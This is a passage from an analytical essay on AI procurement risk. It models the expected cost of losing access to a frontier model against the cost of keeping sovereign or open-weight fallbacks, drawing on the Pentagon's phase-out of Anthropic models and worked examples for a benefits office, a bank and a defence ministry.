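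The €7.3m is too high, though, because it implies that the agency would lose €73m in a year over a service worth €20m. In a long outage, L would fall as the agency hired temporary staff, brought back old forms and dropped less important work. When US defence staff began giving up Anthropic's models in March 2026, some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

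Suppose the loss stays at €0.2m a day for a month and then drops to the service's ordinary value of about €55,000 a day. A year's outage then costs €24m, and the expected yearly cost is €2.4m. That is only slightly worse than using the sovereign model alone. The fallback's figure doesn't change, because the agency switches before its staff have time to adapt.

A real buyer risks both kinds of cut-off and can add their expected costs together. With a 10 per cent chance of a 19-day cut-off and a 1 per cent chance of a year-long one, the expected annual cost is €0.62m for the frontier model alone, €2m for the sovereign model and €0.37m for the frontier model with a fallback.

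### Which inputs decide the result?

Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten, so a buyer needs to know how wrong each guess can be before the answer changes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, covers these tipping points under the name "switching values". For a fallback, they follow from one inequality. Adding it to a frontier model saves money when

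c < p × (D − t) × (L − g)

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as they were, with L constant.

| Input | Figure used | A fallback saves money in a 19-day cut-off if it is | And in a year-long cut-off if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-off, p | 10% a year | above 9.1% | above 0.4% |
| Loss per day, L | €0.2m | above €0.18m | above €0.014m |
| Standby cost, c | €0.3m a year | below €0.33m | below €7.1m |
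| Days to switch, t | 2 | below 3.6 | below 350 |

For short cut-offs, a small change in any input can reverse the result, so a buyer who expects nothing worse than a repeat of June can reasonably choose to have a fallback or go without. For year-long cut-offs, a fallback is worth having despite almost any error in the inputs. Even if L falls after a month, the fallback pays for itself once the yearly chance of such a cut-off exceeds 1.4 per cent. The length of cut-off that a buyer wants to survive therefore matters more than a precise estimate of how likely it is.

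Whether to keep the frontier model at all depends on the size of the penalty. In this example, using the sovereign model alone is cheapest if G is below about €0.34m a year, or 1.7 per cent of the service's value. The gap may well be that small for routine letters and summaries, but it rarely is for long jobs that an agent does alone.

If a buyer won't pay for a fallback, the sovereign model is the better choice when they expect to lose more than G ÷ L days of frontier service a year. In this example the threshold is ten days. A 10 per cent chance of a 19-day cut-off is an expected loss of 1.9 days, so the frontier model is still the better choice.

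Manufacturers face the same choice. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies* (Tomlin, 2006) studies a firm that can buy from a cheap supplier that sometimes fails or a more expensive one that doesn't. In a special case where the reliable supplier can't raise its output at short notice, a firm that cares only about average cost picks a single strategy: it holds stock, buys only from the reliable supplier, or accepts the disruptions. An agency can't hold stock, because it can't answer letters before they arrive. But if it has a copy of an open-weight model and the machines to run it, it has a reliable supplier that can expand quickly, so it doesn't have to choose between using only that supplier and accepting disruptions.

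Tomlin also found that the length and frequency of disruptions matter, as well as the share of time a supplier is in service. In the example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 19 days and a 1 per cent chance of losing 190 days both average 1.9 lost days a year, so each costs an unprotected buyer €0.38m. With a fallback, the rare long cut-off costs €0.31m and the more frequent short one €0.35m, because the agency makes the expensive switch less often when cut-offs are rare.

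An average can also mislead a buyer with a small budget. An expected loss of €2.4m a year can mean no loss in nine years out of ten and a bill of €24m in the tenth. A large ministry can absorb that bill, but a hospital trust might not be able to. The trust therefore has good reason to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to remove the risk, as people do when they insure a house.

### Seven months to replace one model

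The example allows two days for the switch. The best evidence on how long it takes without preparation comes from the US Defense Department, which had to remove Anthropic's models after a dispute with the company over military use. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, but had given departments that already depended on it six months. In mid-March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

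*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The original target was the end of August, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) says the BBC reported on 5 October, just over seven months after the order, that the department had stopped using the tools.

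Installing another model was simple, according to a source close to Palantir, the software company that hosts models on the military's secure networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the swap at minutes. Changing what had been built around the model took longer. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and helping choose targets, because it relied on instructions and workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool. Staff lost the agents they had set up to sift data. Security officials had to approve each replacement for secret networks. One contractor, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, estimated in March that approval could take 12 to 18 months for an existing system. The department moved faster, but it was acting under a direct order from the president.

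Staff also have to unlearn the habits they formed with the old model. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and a former Pentagon official, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. In the formula, g covers only the weaker model's lower quality, so the real penalty may be higher for the first few weeks because reviewers are also worse at catching mistakes.

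The department kept using Claude during the phase-out, so it never lost the full value of the service. A sudden order would not have allowed this. If the agency in the example held a fallback but needed 200 days to bring it into use, a year-long cut-off would cost an expected €1.9m a year, even with L falling after the first month, compared with €0.54m if the switch took two days. In a 19-day cut-off, the agency that needed 200 days would regain access before its fallback was working, so the €0.3m a year it had paid would have brought no benefit.

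Some of the replacements turned out well. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had led the department's side of the dispute, so he had reason to praise the result. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers, but models can change a lot in six months. Michael also called it a mistake to rely on any single model, because that model might have fallen behind. That argument doesn't depend on whether he or the contractor was right.

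One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on the government's systems. The official blamed this on missing connections, since staff using the department's general platform couldn't build agents or have the model work inside their email. A fallback that isn't connected to the organisation's files and software may therefore be far less useful than a buyer would expect from its test score.

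### What should the fallback be?

The cheapest fallback is an older model from the same developer, which would have been enough for nearly everyone in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* (2026), a law firm's account, confirms that the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so each day a customer lost only the difference in value between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If that difference was worth 3 per cent of the agency's €20m service, 19 days cost it about €31,000. The loss of €0.2m a day applies only if a cut-off removes every model the agency could quickly switch to.

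The advisory firm Gartner nevertheless warned company boards that going back to an earlier model from the same provider is "rarely sufficient" for critical work. *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* urges companies to pay for minimum backup options immediately. The warning is too strong as a description of June, and another Gartner note calls the immediate impact limited. But it is right about a wider order, because an order against a whole company, or all of a country's companies, would cut off access to the older models too.

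A second American developer protects against a dispute with the first, and the switch can be quick if a contract is already in place. An open-weight model at a domestic host also protects against the US government cutting off every closed American model. A copy on the buyer's own machines still works if the host fails as well, but it has the highest standby cost. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations keep the weights themselves, with enough computing capacity to run them, because a government can shut down a download site or hosted service as well as access to a closed model. They also recommend contracts that include notice and a transition period, where the supplier will agree. The United States gives its own national security bodies similar advice in NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, which tells them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control.

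The research firm Forrester's *Total Recall* argues against switching to a non-American model, because a European or Chinese one has its own export rules and its own government behind it. This is a good objection to replacing one supplier with another, but a weaker one to using both. If an American and a Chinese source each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of both failing in the same year is 1 per cent. Forrester itself recommends foreign models as backups.

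### What the formula leaves out

A fallback does not protect confidentiality, because the frontier model's supplier has already received every prompt. A buyer can add this risk as a separate yearly cost, counting only the extra chance of exposure compared with self-hosting, which has security risks too. If a serious exposure of its records would do €50m of harm, an extra 1 per cent chance each year adds €0.5m to the yearly cost of both arrangements that use the frontier model. In the 19-day case, the sovereign model becomes the cheapest option once the extra chance exceeds 3.3 per cent a year.

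Some duties cannot sensibly be given a monetary value. A court must not lose a prisoner's appeal, and an official who breaks secrecy law cannot defend it by pointing to the savings. When the British government revised its appraisal rules, HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts* announced that officials must not use benefit-cost ratios "as a crude pass/fail test". For an AI buyer, the practical way to respect such a duty is to treat it as a limit. If no claimant may wait more than five days for a payment, the office first rules out every arrangement that could cause a longer wait and then picks the cheapest of the rest.

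The formula also assumes that the fallback works. If an alliance broke down, a foreign government might restrict cloud services and chip software along with the models. If the agency's fallback runs on an American-owned cloud, and half of all year-long cut-offs would also cut off that cloud, the expected yearly cost rises from €0.54m to about €1.6m, with L falling after the first month. A sovereign model on the same cloud would fail just as often, so the remedy in either case is to move off American-owned clouds.

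A tested fallback gives a buyer bargaining power even if nothing ever fails. A supplier can ask for more at the next renewal if it knows the customer would need seven months to leave rather than two days. No buyer can put a reliable figure on this benefit before the negotiation, but it still counts in the fallback's favour.

Being able to wait also has value, because the gap between controllable and frontier models might close on the agency's kind of work. Suppose the gap is equally likely to close or stay the same within a year, and that closing it would reduce the penalty from €2m to €0.2m a year. An agency that commits to a sovereign model now pays an expected €4.2m over three years. Committing to a frontier model with a fallback for the same period costs about €1.05m, assuming 19-day cut-offs. If the agency commits to the frontier model and fallback for only one year and then chooses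 again, the expected three-year cost falls to €0.9m, because it can move to the sovereign model if the gap has closed. The most it should pay for the right to leave early is therefore €0.15m, the difference between the two frontier options.

### How the "Buy versus Build" framework compares

The fullest published alternative to this calculation is *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments by Lu and colleagues from February 2026. They ask officials to weigh seven things: sovereignty, privacy and security, cost, economic development, the country's resources, how well a model fits the national context, and how costs and capabilities will change. They offer no formula or weights and hold that no single answer is right for every country.

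The list covers much that the formula misses, including, under national context, languages that commercial developers neglect and models that default to another country's law. But because the list has no weights and every option does well on something, an official can use it to defend almost any choice. The formula can make a guess look precise. They work best together. A buyer can use the list to find what matters and the formula to check whether it is large enough to change the decision.

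The size of the penalty also depends on an item from Lu and colleagues' list, whether people will use the system and keep using it. Suppose a sovereign assistant does each task 10 per cent less well, and half the staff stop using it as a result. The organisation then loses 55 per cent of the service's value, because only half the work still gets help and that help is worth 90 per cent as much. Tests of answer quality would show only the 10 per cent loss. Cost can also stop people using a model. Singapore's SEA-LION team learned that its users could not afford to run its 70-billion-parameter model, so it reduced the next version to 27 billion parameters.

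Owning a system doesn't guarantee it works well. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot it developed internally, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a reliable commercial model connected to the official texts may be safer.

Their guide also deals with timing better than the formula does. A government that puts off learning to train and run models builds up what they call "capability debt". Catching up gets harder even while computing gets cheaper, because the skill comes only from practice. They therefore favour small early investments, such as pilot projects and national tests, which keep the option to build open. For an ordinary public body, a fallback in regular use serves the same purpose on a smaller scale, because the staff who maintain it learn how to run a model before they have to.

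### A procedure for buyers

Gathering reliable inputs takes longer than the arithmetic, which takes an afternoon. HM Treasury advises matching the effort to a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk, so a town council with one chatbot can do a short version of each step below.

1. List every use of AI, including the models inside bought software. Forrester recommends recording each workflow that names a specific model in its code, and asking suppliers which models they use and whether they have tested a fallback of their own.
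2. Sort the uses by sensitivity, tolerable outage and difficulty. Sensitivity decides which suppliers may lawfully see the data. Tolerable outage decides whether the use needs a fallback and how fast the switch must be. Difficulty gives a first idea of the penalty.
3. Test the candidates on the organisation's own past cases, with the software and documents that staff would really use.
4. Turn the test results into money or hours, put them into the formulas, and look for the switching values.
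5. Rehearse the switch on a working day, and measure how long it takes and how much work gets done.
6. Decide in advance what would reopen the question. Lu and colleagues suggest a widening gap, a big improvement in open models, a change in a supplier's prices or policies, and new regulations.

The sorting already settles many cases, and the formulas are for the uses that remain. If the law requires the data to stay in the country, the buyer compares only the options that keep it there. If a controllable model does the work nearly as well as the best one, the buyer can use it alone. If the buyer could manage without any model for longer than the cut-off it fears would last, it can rent the frontier model without a fallback.

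Most buyers will find the test the hardest step, and it needs more cases than they might expect. If two models are right 98 and 95 per cent of the time, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 cases, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell them apart. With 300 cases each the margin is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.6. Giving both models the same cases usually narrows the margin. Staff should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record how serious each mistake is. Using an AI model as the marker is cheaper, but Lu and colleagues point out that it is circular to have a model judge a task when nobody has yet shown that models do it well.

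Confidential cases are a problem because the buyer is not allowed to send them to a foreign service, even for a test. Staff can remove the identifying details or write artificial cases that resemble the real ones. If neither is possible, the foreign service probably wasn't a lawful option for that work.

A rehearsal should include the people as well as the software. Woodward and Rogoyski want organisations to test switching models regularly for security-critical work. An office could also send one request in twenty to the fallback model throughout the year, so that staff would know its typical mistakes before they depended on it. Kahn was worried about the lack of this knowledge at the Pentagon.

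### Three buyers work it out

The benefits office that drafts 1,000 letters a day handles personal data, but this example assumes that it may use an outside supplier under a proper contract. The weaker model's extra mistakes take up 15 staff hours a day, which costs €150,000 a year at €40 an hour over 250 working days. Without any model, each letter takes a clerk an extra quarter of an hour, which costs €10,000 a day. A 19-day cut-off contains about 13 working days and would cost about €130,000, so at a 10 per cent yearly chance the expected loss is only €13,000 a year.

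On cost alone, the office would rent the frontier model and accept the risk. But 13 days of backlog would leave some claimants unable to pay their rent, so the office sets a limit of a few days, which rules out that arrangement. Adding a fallback at a domestic host, at €20,000 a year for the contract and testing, brings the expected total to about €21,000, far below the €150,000 penalty.

A better test, which gives both models the right official pages, could reverse this. If the gap shrinks from 3 points to 0.3, the penalty falls to €15,000 a year. That is less than the fallback costs, so the office should use the domestic host's model for everything.

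A bank's fraud team has less time and faces a cleverer opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski note that banks already use machine learning at scale to spot suspicious payments. Suppose a language model reads the cases these systems flag, and the best closed model stops €3m more fraud a year than the best one the bank can control. A day without either model costs €0.5m, and a fallback on the bank's own servers costs €0.8m a year. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a 19-day cut-off, the expected annual cost is €0.95m for the closed model alone, €3m for the controllable model alone, and €0.82m for the closed model with a fallback that takes over within an hour.

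If the switch takes two days, that last figure rises to €0.91m and most of the advantage disappears. The bank should therefore pay for a fast switch before paying for a slightly better fallback. DORA already requires it to have a tested exit plan for important functions, so it must spend part of the €0.8m anyway. It also needs to repeat the test several times a year, because fraudsters change their methods and the €3m may grow.

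A defence ministry starts with the sensitivity of its material, which nearly settles the choice for secret files. It still has to choose between a model whose weights it holds and a closed one on a disconnected system, which depends largely on how long each would run without foreign help. For material it may share, such as plans for moving ordinary supplies, it can use the formulas if it corrects for the fact that a cut-off is most likely during a crisis, when a day without the model would also do the most harm.

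Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a year-long cut-off at 2 per cent a year, and a lost day costs €0.2m in peacetime but €2m in a war. At the peacetime rate, relying on the frontier model alone has an expected cost of €1.5m a year, which looks better than a sovereign model with a €2m penalty. If the cut-off comes during a war, the expected cost is €14.6m. Adding a fallback that takes over in two days reduces this to €0.42m, using the earlier standby cost and daily penalty. If the fallback takes 60 days, the expected cost is €2.7m, and the ministry would do better to use the sovereign model every day for €2m. To make sure it can switch quickly, the ministry should get the fallback approved for its networks in peacetime and have its officers practise with the frontier model switched off.
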